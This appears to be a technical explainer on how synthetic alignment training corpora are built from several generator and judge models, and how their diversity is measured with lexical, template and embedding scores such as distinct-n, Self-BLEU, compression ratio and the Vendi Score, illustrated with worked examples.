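# Measuring diversity and homogenization in synthetic alignment corpora

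## What a synthetic alignment corpus is and what can vary in it

A language model usually learns first to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. It then trains on smaller datasets that shape its behaviour, such as what it refuses or how it weighs honesty against kindness. A *synthetic alignment corpus* is one of these smaller datasets in which language models wrote or labelled some or all of the examples.

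A *source* is anything that produces part of the corpus. It may be a *generator* (a language model that writes training texts), a *judge* (a model or person that scores texts or picks the better of two) or a pool of human authors. A corpus from one source is likely to carry that source's habits throughout, which is one reason to mix several. Mixing sources doesn't guarantee diversity, so the diversity of the mixture has to be measured. The concern is *homogenization*, a loss of diversity relative to a stated reference such as human answers to the same prompts or an earlier corpus.

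### The main kinds of text

The simplest kind is the example answer, which is a user's message followed by the reply the developer wants. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set that Anthropic made for its Claude models. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant replies in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The set is small, about 3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

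A preference pair consists of a prompt, two candidate answers and a judge's label marking one answer as better. Developers use many of these pairs to train a preference model, which then scores new answers during later training. Because the label records the judgment, a thousand pairs may contain two thousand quite different answers but reflect only one judge's taste. Judges can also filter example answers, and the choice of judge matters there too. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered a set of transcripts with a prompted language model, the trained model behaved somewhat better than before. Filtering by their preference model's scores worked less well, and they suspect that the preference model was badly calibrated for that kind of situation.

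The third kind consists of documents that look like ordinary web pages, reports or fiction, and that describe or illustrate the character a model should have without putting it in a conversation. Anthropic's set included roughly 12,000 short stories, in which the narration gives an AI character's reasons as well as its actions, and documents that discuss the constitution. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made two versions of such material. One consisted of documents built around the situations in their own tests, and the other of 5,219 public-domain fiction texts with well-behaved AI systems written into them. A developer can also combine kinds. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, put advice conversations and stories into a single corpus of about 18,000 texts.

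### From a written rule to finished documents

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how such documents are made. Midtraining is a stage between the first, general training and the later training on conversations. The team tested whether documents at that stage durably change what a model is trying to do, and found that often they did not. Their main corpora are about an invented world, "Dispatch", in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages.

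The corpus is based on a written rule, the "Charter", for assigning runs to crews. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill rating is at least the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with three tie-breakers if needed. Price is not a criterion, whereas a rival rule, "Coin", assigns the run to the cheapest crew. The team divided the Charter into twelve topics and wrote two variants of each, one for documents that work through a case to a decision and one for documents that only describe the practice. Each planned document must cover one of the resulting 24 components.

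A grid then fixes setting and format. It crosses 36 domains with 68 document types, which are mostly office paper: incident reports, meeting minutes, press releases, checklists, the odd oral history. For each slot in the grid a planning model, GPT-5.6 Terra, proposes a title, an audience and a one-sentence summary. By the paper's account the planner worked from a 52-word background description and saw neither rule, so that Charter and Coin documents could share the same plans. The planner prompt that the paper prints does contain the assigned component, and names the Charter in it, so the blinding may have been less complete than the description suggests. (The printed prompt might also come from later batches that covered the Charter alone.)

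Four generators write the drafts in fixed shares: GPT-5.6 Luna 45 percent, Gemini 3.7 Flash 25 percent, and GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3 Flash 15 percent each. Each plan goes to one generator, which writes two drafts from it, one for each rule. The generator then criticises each draft and rewrites it from scratch. Part of the criticism concerns diversity, since the prompt asks the generator to look for any "recurring structural pattern" that would become too common if every document had it.

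GPT-5.6 Terra also judges the finished documents. It checks whether each document states the rule correctly, covers its component, reasons correctly in any worked case, adds no decision factor of its own and reads as a plausible standalone text. A document that fails any of these checks is removed. Scripts also remove very short texts, texts that copy twelve consecutive words of the rule, and near-duplicates. Of the 117,501 documents in the batches that served both rules, 94,733 (80.6 percent) passed. The team then selected about 47.5 million tokens for each rule from these documents, balancing components and document types.

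### Where several sources can enter, and why developers mix them

This pipeline has at least five stages where the source can vary: writing the rule, planning, drafting, rewriting and judging. Baines and colleagues used several sources only for drafting and rewriting, and the sources for those two stages don't vary independently because each generator rewrites its own work. One of the four generators also did all the planning and judging, so "a mixture of four models" is an accurate but incomplete description of the corpus.

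Other teams assign different steps to different models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses three Claude models in succession: Opus 4.6 writes the background description, Sonnet 4.6 lists suitable document types and Haiku 4.5 writes the documents. Cost is presumably part of the reason, since the smallest model does most of the writing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposing document types and Hermes 4 70B doing a rewriting pass. In both cases, every finished document passes through the same last model. If that model has a strong style of its own, using different models in earlier steps may have little effect on the prose.

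The last step can also strongly affect content. Claude did every step of making the advice set in *Teaching Claude Why*, ending with a rewrite of each answer against the relevant part of the constitution. The trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of test cases when the team left out this rewrite, but in only 2 percent when they left out an earlier step in which Claude improved the user's prompt. The source that revises a text may therefore influence the result more than the source that drafted it, so a record that lists only the drafter can mislead.

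Baines and colleagues give no reason for mixing models in their account of the pipeline. The general argument is that generators differ in what they tend to produce and omit, so each supplies some of what the others miss, and that a judge model that did not write the text is less likely to accept its mistakes. Direct evidence for the first claim is thin, and one of the clearer tests comes from another field. *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026) reports on speech recognisers trained on conversations generated by language models. The best pair of generators beat the best single one by only 0.19 percentage points of word error. The best mixture of three did worse than the best pair, and mixtures of four and five did worse still. A generator's performance on its own also did not predict its usefulness in a mixture. Gemini did much better than Qwen when each was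 used alone, yet Qwen appeared in two of the five best mixtures and Gemini in none. Some mixtures contained less speech in total, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Speech data is very different from moral advice, but the result is evidence against assuming that each added generator helps.

A developer may also have reason not to mix models. Lowet and Kurzeja used Claude Opus 5 as generator, rewriter and scorer because it was Anthropic's "most aligned" model at the time. If one model behaves better than the rest, texts from other models may introduce conduct the developer does not want.

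### Variety, balance and disparity

"Diversity" covers several properties, and a score that responds to one may miss another. *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* (Stirling, 2007) provides the usual division into three properties, each necessary and none sufficient alone. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (Van Dam, 2019) defines *variety* as the number of categories present, *balance* as how evenly the items are spread over those categories, and *disparity* as how far the categories differ.

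If the categories are generators, a corpus from four generators has more variety than a corpus from two. The four-generator corpus has poor balance if one generator produced 97 percent of the texts. It has low disparity if all four generators are versions of the same model, no matter how evenly the texts are divided among them.

A convenient way to put variety and balance into one figure is the *effective number*: the number of equally common categories that would give the observed diversity. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a category is. With *pᵢ* as the share of category *i*,

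effective number = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

Suppose three generators wrote 80, 10 and 10 percent of a corpus. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, so the effective number of generators is exp(0.639) = 1.89. If each had written a third, the entropy would be ln 3 and the effective number would be exactly 3, the maximum for three generators.

The four generators of the Dispatch corpora, at 45, 25, 15 and 15 percent, have an effective number of 3.58. But Luna and Terra both come from OpenAI, so with developers as the categories, the shares become 60, 25 and 15 percent and the effective number falls to 2.55. Both figures are correct, but the first measures diversity across generators and the second across developers, and the formula doesn't determine which to use. It also ignores disparity, so three models that share the work equally score 3 whether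 they are nearly identical or unrelated. These shares describe the drafts, and the finished corpus has different shares if the judge failed one generator's drafts more often than another's.

All of this requires a way to sort texts into categories. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) lists three options: use existing labels, such as topic or language; let an algorithm group similar texts; or treat every text as its own category. It adds that many differences of interest, such as those between dialects, have no clear boundaries. Moral positions seem at least as hard to divide cleanly.

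### Four things that can vary

Su and colleagues also complain that people call datasets "diverse" without saying in what respect. Variety, balance and disparity describe how something is spread out, so anyone who claims a dataset is diverse still has to specify what is spread out. For alignment corpora, it helps to distinguish four things that can vary.

- *Wording* is the choice of words and phrases. "Tell her" and "let her know" differ in wording and in almost nothing else.
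- *Style* is the manner and form of a text: formal or chatty, a checklist or a short story.
- *Subject matter* is what the text is about, such as medical records, a broken vase or a ship's crew.
- *Values and judgments* concern what a text treats as right. A *value* is a consideration that the text counts as a reason, such as honesty or loyalty, and a *judgment* is the verdict it reaches in a particular case. The position a text takes on a question that allows more than one is its *stance*.

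Wording, style, subject matter and values can vary independently. In the Charter corpus, wording varies from document to document, style varies over 68 document types and subject matter over 36 domains, but the values do not vary, since every document endorses the same rule. The Charter and Coin corpora share the same plans and generators but differ on whether a clerk should follow the Charter or save money. Someone who skimmed both for variety of vocabulary and format might well find little difference between them.

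Lowet and Kurzeja built one corpus from Claude's constitution and a control corpus from a handbook on careful work that contains no values, using nearly the same pipeline for both. After filtering, the two had similar diversity statistics. This suited their purposes, since they wanted corpora that differed only in values, but a reader could not tell from those statistics alone which corpus taught ethics.

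### Diversity is not quality, coverage or fidelity

Several related ideas get confused with diversity, and the closest is *quality*. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, describe quality as correctness, or closeness to the kind of data the developer wants. Unlike diversity, which only a collection can have, quality can belong to a single text. Havrilla and colleagues find that the two often trade off in training data. This can happen when a judge rejects unusual documents more often than ordinary ones, so that each round of filtering raises quality and narrows the corpus. The Dispatch team's last step works against this narrowing by selecting documents to keep types and components in balance.

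*Coverage* means that a corpus includes everything on some list. Havrilla and colleagues count coverage as part of diversity, but it is useful to separate them here. A Charter corpus with documents spread evenly over eleven of the twelve topics has a high effective number, 11, even though it has no documents on the twelfth. Unlike diversity, coverage can only be measured against a list from outside the corpus.

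*Fidelity to a population* is how closely the proportions in a corpus match those in some group of people. Suppose nine people in ten would report a colleague who pads his expenses and one in ten would not. A corpus with the same split has an effective number of 1.38. A corpus split half and half scores 2, so it is more diverse but less faithful. Many complaints about language models are really about fidelity. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes "mode collapse", the tendency of models to over-produce the most common patterns in their training data, as a failure to match a distribution, which then reduces diversity.

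The same paper argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, because people disagree about which differences matter. A developer's context is fairly concrete, and developers often want less diversity of one kind and more of another. Baines and colleagues summarise earlier practice as varying document types, scenarios and framings while keeping the target content consistent across the corpus. Their judge enforces this consistency by failing any document that adds to the Charter's reasons for choosing a crew, however original the document is. Rios-Sialer calls alignment training itself a deliberate homogenization toward conduct that developers consider safe, but objects that it also narrows a model in ways nobody intended.

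A rise in diversity can therefore be good or bad. If a company wants its model to refuse help with fraud in every setting, its corpus should contain many settings but only one answer. On a question where reasonable people differ, the same company may want the corpus to contain several stances. A score that adds up all four kinds of variation cannot distinguish these cases.

### Two small corpora

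To illustrate the difference, suppose a user has broken their sister's heirloom, and the sister blames the movers. The user asks what to do, and each of two corpora contains four answers.

| Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|
| "Tell her the truth today." | "You should tell her the truth now." |
| "Honesty matters most here, so confess." | "You should tell her the truth later." |
| "I would come clean with my sister." | "You should never tell her the truth." |
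| "Do not hide what happened from your sibling." | "You should ask whether she wants the truth." |

Corpus A varies the wording of its answers, which share few words and follow different sentence patterns, but all four tell the user to own up. In Corpus B the judgment varies instead, so the answers recommend four different actions even though they all open with "You should" and most differ by only a word or two.

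The first answer in A includes "today" and the other three leave the timing open, so counting A as a single verdict means ignoring timing there, even though B counts "now" and "later" as different verdicts. Also, only one of the eight answers, "Honesty matters most here, so confess", names a value. The answers in B disagree about what to do but give no reasons, and two people could both answer "later" because of different values, one to spare the sister's feelings and the other to put off an awkward conversation.

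## Counting words, phrases and sentence patterns

The simplest diversity scores count repetition. They need no labels and no judgment about meaning, and most of them run quickly on a large corpus. The two small corpora about the broken heirloom are a convenient test of these scores.

### Distinct-n and the type-token ratio

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a corpus divided by the total number of n-grams. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to measure a fault of early neural chatbots, which gave safe stock replies to almost any message. Four lines, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of the replies from a standard model trained on film subtitles. The model's distinct-1 was 0.0056, compared with 0.0184 for a version that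 penalised generic replies.

With the heirloom answers in lower case and without punctuation, and with n-grams counted inside each answer, the scores are:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (single words) | 26/26 = 1.00 | 13/29 = 0.45 |
| Distinct-2 (word pairs) | 22/22 = 1.00 | 14/25 = 0.56 |

So the corpus with one verdict gets the highest possible score, and the corpus with four verdicts gets about half of it.

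Published figures don't all use the same formula. Li and colleagues divided the number of different word pairs by the number of words, which would give A a score of 22/26 = 0.85 even though A repeats nothing. Other papers add up distinct-1 to distinct-4 and report the sum as an "n-gram diversity score" with a maximum of 4.

Linguists call distinct-1 the *type-token ratio*. Its moving-average form calculates the ratio in a fixed-length window, moves the window one word at a time and averages the results. This stops the score from falling just because a text is long, but it misses repeated words that are too far apart to fit in one window. With a seven-word window, Corpus B scores 1.00, the same as A, because no seven-word stretch of B contains the same word twice. A longer window would cover parts of several answers, so the score would depend on the order of the answers.

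### Entropy, overlap and compression

Distinct-n doesn't distinguish repetition spread over many phrases from repetition concentrated in one. *N-gram entropy* does, because it applies the entropy formula from the previous section to each n-gram's share of the total. In Corpus B, four words occur four times each ("you", "should", "the", "truth"), two occur three times and seven occur once. The entropy is 2.38, so the effective number of words is 10.8, compared with 13 different words. The effective number for Corpus A is 26. Chaudhary (2025), in *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data*, suggests dividing the entropy by the value it would have if no n-gram recurred, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Corpus B then scores 0.71.

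*Self-BLEU* measures overlap between texts. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) scores each generated text using all the others as references and averages the scores, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity. In "You should tell her the truth now", five of the six word pairs also occur in another answer in B. If single words and word pairs count equally, Self-BLEU is 0.71 for B and 0 for A.

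The method compares every text with every other one, so doubling the corpus roughly quadruples the computation. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls it intractable for large collections. The number of texts also affects the result, since a phrase is more likely to appear in ten thousand references than in a hundred. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) says Zhu and colleagues left this number unclear, and uses 1,000 sentences.

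Compressing the corpus takes less compute. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) uses the *compression ratio*, the original size divided by the compressed size. (The paper's prose describes the inverse, but its formula and figures use this version.) Higher values mean less diversity. Chaudhary's example of one "Call an Uber" and a hundred copies of "Play the music" scores 16.3, while news summaries by journalists score about 2.3. Gzip only finds repeats within about 32 kilobytes, so the order of the texts matters here too, and a corpus sorted by generator can look more repetitive than the same corpus shuffled.

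### Repeated sentence patterns

All of these scores can miss a generator that reuses one sentence structure with different words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replace each word with a tag for its part of speech and search for sequences of four to eight tags that recur across a corpus. They keep the hundred most frequent sequences and call them *templates*. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. In Corpus B, the answers that end in "now" and "later" have identical tags throughout.

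The *template rate* is the share of texts that contain at least one template. A longer text is more likely to contain one, so the paper also reports templates per word. It also reports the compression ratio of the tag sequences. In summaries of film reviews, 95 percent of model outputs contained a six-tag template on average, compared with 38 percent of human-written texts. In reviews of medical evidence, the figures were much closer, at 88 and 83 percent, because people also follow a formula when writing those. An alignment corpus made of incident reports and checklists would probably have a high template rate whether people or models wrote it.

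More random word sampling had little effect on the template rate of one model's film summaries, which stayed between 95.8 and 97.8 percent across eight sampling settings.

In the paper's small test on synthetic training data, the open model OLMo-7B wrote textbook passages, blog posts and stories from the instructions used to create Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset. Of these texts, 99.1 percent contained a template, compared with 82.6 percent of those the model wrote by continuing random snippets of its training data. The difference in templates per word was smaller, 0.014 compared with 0.012, so text length may explain some of the gap.

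### Why large corpora and long texts score lower

Each word added to a corpus increases the denominator of distinct-1, but only new words increase the numerator. Suppose Corpus A gains a fifth answer, "Do not tell her what happened." All six words already occur in A, so distinct-1 drops from 26/26 to 26/32 = 0.81, even though the new answer is the corpus's first dissenting verdict.

The fall happens even if nothing about the writing changes. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, give the expected number of different words when a source draws *C* words at random from a vocabulary of *V*, each word being equally likely:

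expected different words = *V* [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*].

With their vocabulary of 30,522, the formula gives:

| Words drawn | Different words expected | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 984 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 8,527 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 29,369 | 0.29 |
| 47.5 million | 30,522 | 0.0006 |

The last row is about the size of each Dispatch corpus. At that scale distinct-1 is close to zero for any corpus, so comparing it with a smaller corpus's distinct-1 is pointless. Psychologists had the same problem in the 1940s, when they used the ratio on children's speech and found that it fell as a child talked more.

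Liu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the observed number of different words by the expected number, which gives 1 in every row of the table. They compared the original and adjusted scores with crowdworkers' ratings of ten methods for generating dialogue. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten methods is a small sample, and raters tend to confuse diversity with quality, as Tevet and Berant found when they tested diversity measures. Real words are also far from equally likely, and on Twitter data the adjusted score still fell as texts got longer.

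The other remedies make the corpora the same size before scoring them:

- *Equal-size samples* take the same number of words from each corpus. Taking the same number of texts isn't enough if one corpus has longer texts. Random draws differ, so it is better to take several and report the spread.
- *Truncation* cuts every text to a common length. This removes the endings, so a stock closing line disappears from the count.
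- *Moving windows* keep all the text but lose repetition between distant passages, as the seven-word window did with Corpus B.

### Which scores are redundant

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* contains the most systematic comparison of these scores. It had six models summarise 500 articles from each of two news datasets, computed nine scores for every model, and found that most of the scores moved together. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other n-gram scores, so reporting distinct-n as well adds little. It correlated only weakly with Self-BLEU. *Self-repetition*, which counts how often a text's four-word sequences turn up in other texts, was also fairly independent. The paper recommends reporting four scores (the compression ratio of the words, that of the part-of-speech tags, self-repetition and Self-BLEU), always with the length of the texts.

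Scores in the distinct-n family correlated strongly with text length. For example, full articles of about 452 words each had an n-gram diversity score of 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. With all summaries cut to the same length, every model's text compressed more than the human summaries on one dataset, which indicates more repetition. On the other dataset, GPT-4 and StableBeluga did slightly better than the human writers, so the usual claim that people write more diversely holds for most of these comparisons but not all.

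Controlling for length can also change a ranking. The team measured the following compression ratios for five datasets of instructions for training chatbots (lower is more diverse).

| Dataset | Mainly written by | As published | Length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | people | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | people | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Open Assistant | people | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| Alpaca | models | 3.12 | 3.30 |
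| Unnatural Instructions | models | 4.19 | 6.04 |

Dolly drops from first place to third, and Open Assistant rises from third to first. The two model-written sets come last either way, which makes that part of the result more believable. The team skipped Self-BLEU and the other pairwise scores here because they estimated that these would take 48 to 800 hours to run on about 50,000 instructions.

### A test on persona prompting

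One popular way to make synthetic data more varied is to tell the generator to write as a particular person. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) used the scores described above to test whether this works.

They began with user prompts. Two persona-derived sets had compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.58 and 2.47 for two human-written sets. The persona-derived sets were also worse on all four other scores. The paper neither reports nor equalises the lengths of these prompts, so some of the difference could again be the length effect.

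The experiment on answers is more careful. It used 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly, for which human answers exist, and 100 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of model-written character descriptions. A detailed persona might be "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and its coarse version just "a PR manager". Models answered each prompt with no persona, with the coarse one and with the detailed one. The team then paired prompts and personas at random 100 times, so that in each round a different persona answered each prompt, and averaged the scores. (The paper speaks of 100,000 answers per persona condition, although 100 prompts times 100 personas makes 10,000.)

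| Compression ratio (lower is more diverse) | Human | No persona | Coarse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, words | 2.51 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, part-of-speech tags | 4.91 | 5.50 | 5.01 | 4.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, words | 2.51 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, part-of-speech tags | 4.91 | 5.73 | 5.41 | 5.38 |

Personas helped a little, and making them more detailed hardly mattered. In some cases, a length limit alone helped as much or more. Telling Llama to keep to about the length of the human answer, with no persona, lowered its compression ratio from 2.77 to 2.57, a bigger improvement than any persona gave it. Detailed personas also worsened Llama's self-repetition, which rose from 1.89 to 2.50. On the compression ratio of words, the two smallest Llama models improved more (0.12 and 0.14) than Llama-3.3-70B (0.06) or DeepSeek (0.09), although the abstract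 says that personas help larger models most.

DeepSeek's words were more varied than the human writers', even without a persona, but its sentence patterns were less varied. Someone who reported only the result for words could therefore claim that the model's writing was more diverse than people's.

The sample answers in the paper are single examples, but they suggest that a persona can add new vocabulary without changing the advice. Asked for day trips near San Francisco, DeepSeek recommended Napa Valley and Muir Woods in all three conditions. With the persona of a PR manager for influencers, it added that they were perfect for travel vlogs. Llama recommended Palm Springs all three times, although it is in the Southern California desert, too far from San Francisco for a day trip.

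### What the counts catch, and how pooling misleads them

Counting phrases is a good way to find boilerplate. A list of the most frequent phrases, with the share of texts that contain each, is often more useful than any single score because it shows a developer what to fix. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) gives such a list for two sets of model-written stories. In the older set, TinyStories, "once upon a time" has a frequency of 59 percent. In SimpleStories, the most common four-word phrase is "took a deep breath", at 7.5 percent, and the list also includes phrases about girls named Mia and boys named Leo. The same method finds stock openings in an alignment corpus, such as advice that always begins by praising the question. Searching for long shared n-grams also finds near-duplicates.

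A paraphrase can score as diverse on all of these measures without adding new meaning. Li and colleagues added a standard technique that penalises overlap between candidate replies. It raised lexical diversity, but they report no gain in diversity of meaning. Their example is "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which use different words to say the same thing.

This weakness matters more when a developer selects texts by these scores. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses a model to generate several candidate requests, measures how much each would add to the diversity of the set so far, and keeps the best. It combines rankings from lexical, syntactic and semantic scores, and discards requests that don't fit the task. A pipeline that only counted different words would do badly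 on Corpus A. "Do not tell her what happened" adds no new words, while "Kindly confess everything immediately" adds three, so the pipeline would keep another confession and reject the only disagreement.

Mixing generators can raise the counts in a similar way. Suppose a generator answers the heirloom question four times with "You should tell her the truth." Distinct-1 is 6/24 = 0.25. Now suppose a second generator supplies two of the four answers instead, both times with "My advice is to come clean." The advice is the same, but Distinct-1 doubles to 12/24 = 0.50, which is higher than the 0.45 of Corpus B with its four verdicts. Distinct-2 also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.50, though it stays below B's 0.56.

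Real generators have characteristic phrases, so some of this effect is likely in any mixed corpus. Self-BLEU is less affected in this example, staying at 1.00 before and after the change because every answer still has an exact duplicate. A developer can also score each generator's texts separately, on samples as large as the one from the pool. If each generator's texts are highly repetitive and only the pool looks varied, the gain comes from differences between the generators' habits, and someone has to read the texts to find out whether the generators also give different advice.

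## Measuring spread with text embeddings

"I would come clean with my sister" and "Honesty matters most here, so confess" give the same advice but share no words, so a score that counts words rates them as unrelated. Embeddings are meant to capture this kind of similarity. An *embedding* is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model assigns to a text, with texts the model treats as similar placed close together. The diversity of a corpus can then be measured by how spread out its vectors are.

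### From a text to a vector

An embedding model is a neural network that computes a vector for each token and combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them. Its training determines which texts get similar vectors. To make similarity reflect meaning, developers typically collect pairs of related texts, such as paraphrases, and train the network to place them closer together than random pairs. A small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, outputs 384 numbers per text, while larger models output several thousand.

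The usual way to compare two vectors is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, suppose three texts have the vectors **a** = (3, 4), **b** = (4, 3) and **c** = (4, −3), each of length 5. The similarity of **a** and **b** is 24/25 = 0.96, that of **b** and **c** is 7/25 = 0.28, and that of **a** and **c** is 0. *Cosine distance* is one minus the similarity, so the three distances are 0.04, 0.72 and 1.

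Most embedding models have a maximum input length and ignore any text beyond it. If a long alignment document works through a case and gives its verdict at the end, the verdict may therefore have no effect on the vector. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that can instead split a text into chunks, embed each chunk and combine the results. This includes the ending, but averaging it with the other chunks dilutes its effect.

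### Average distance

The most common embedding score is the *mean pairwise distance*, the average over all pairs of texts. With *n* texts and *dᵢⱼ* as the distance between texts *i* and *j*,

mean pairwise distance = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ *dᵢⱼ*, summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

For the three vectors above it is (0.04 + 0.72 + 1)/3 = 0.59.

*Rao's quadratic entropy* is a close relative that works with categories as well as single texts. If category *i* has share *pᵢ* of the corpus,

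*Q* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ*.

*Q* is the expected distance between two texts drawn at random from the corpus with replacement. If every text is its own category, *Q* is the mean pairwise distance times (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the two are nearly equal in a large corpus. If the categories are generators, *Q* depends on disparity as well as balance, whereas the effective number does not depend on disparity. With the earlier shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent and a distance of 0.6 between any two generators, *Q* is 0.34 × 0.6 = 0.20. With equal shares it would be 0.40. Halving the distances would halve *Q* in both cases.

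One weakness of average distance is that it levels off as diversity grows. If a corpus has *m* groups of equal size, with texts identical within each group and unrelated across groups, then *Q* = 1 − 1/*m*. Going from two groups to four raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875. Su and colleagues give a real example in the *emb-diversity* paper. They started with 1,000 lines of news, then mixed in research abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text one after another, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. The mean pairwise distance rose from 0.81 to 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95.

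Mean pairwise distance also can't distinguish a few tight clusters from an even spread. Suppose four texts consist of two unrelated pairs of exact duplicates. Of the six distances, two are 0 and four are 1, so the mean is 0.67. Four different texts with a similarity of 1/3 between any two also have a mean of 0.67, even though the first set contains only two different texts.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that does separate these two sets. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* texts, in which each text has similarity 1 with itself. The table must be positive semidefinite, a condition that cosine similarity always meets. Dividing every entry by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1. The score applies the formula for the effective number to these eigenvalues instead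 of to category shares:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The eigenvalues describe how much of the corpus lies in each of several independent directions. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that if a corpus consists of groups of identical texts, and texts from different groups have similarity 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares of the corpus. Groups of 80, 10 and 10 percent give 1.89, the same effective number as before. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one doesn't require anyone to label the groups, and it counts similarities between 0 and 1 in proportion.

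If four texts have the same similarity *s* between every pair, *K* has 1 on the diagonal and *s* everywhere else. Multiplying *K* by the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) scales that vector by 1 + 3*s*. Multiplying *K* by any vector whose entries sum to zero, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), scales that vector by 1 − *s*, and there are three linearly independent vectors of this kind. So the eigenvalues of *K*/4 are (1 + 3*s*)/4 once and (1 − *s*)/4 three times.

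For *s* = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.294 + 3 × 0.260 = 1.074, so the score is exp(1.074) = 2.93. For *s* = 0.8, one eigenvalue is 0.85 and the other three are 0.05, which gives a score of 1.80. At *s* = 1/3 the score is 3.46, compared with 2 for the two pairs of duplicates, which had the same mean distance.

Suppose an embedding model gives every pair of answers in Corpus A a similarity of 0.5 and every pair in Corpus B a similarity of 0.8, because the answers in B share most of their words. Real similarities would vary from pair to pair, but with these assumed values A has 2.93 effective texts and B has 1.80, so the corpus with a single verdict again scores as more diverse. This ranking results from the choice of similarity, not from the formula. If similarity were 1 for two answers with the same verdict and 0 otherwise, A would score 1 and B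 would score 4. Friedman and Dieng accept any suitable similarity, including one based on n-gram overlap, embeddings or (in later work) the gradients a text produces in training, and they warn that a badly chosen one skews the score.

The Vendi Score paper includes a case like the duplicates example. It compares programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. A hidden Markov model was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity. It was the least diverse by the Vendi Score, because its output contained many clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

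The standard score gives little weight to rare items, which matters if a corpus contains a few unusual texts on purpose. Pasarkar and Dieng add a setting *q*, the order of the score:

Vendi Score of order *q* = exp[(1/(1 − *q*)) ln Σ λᵢ^*q*].

The standard score is the limit at *q* = 1, and smaller values of *q* give rare items more weight. If one group makes up 97 percent of a corpus and three unrelated groups make up 1 percent each, the standard score is 1.18, which is hard to distinguish from the score of a corpus with no minority groups. At *q* = 0.1, the score is 3.25. At infinite *q*, it depends only on the largest eigenvalue and is 1.03. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinity for detecting duplicates.

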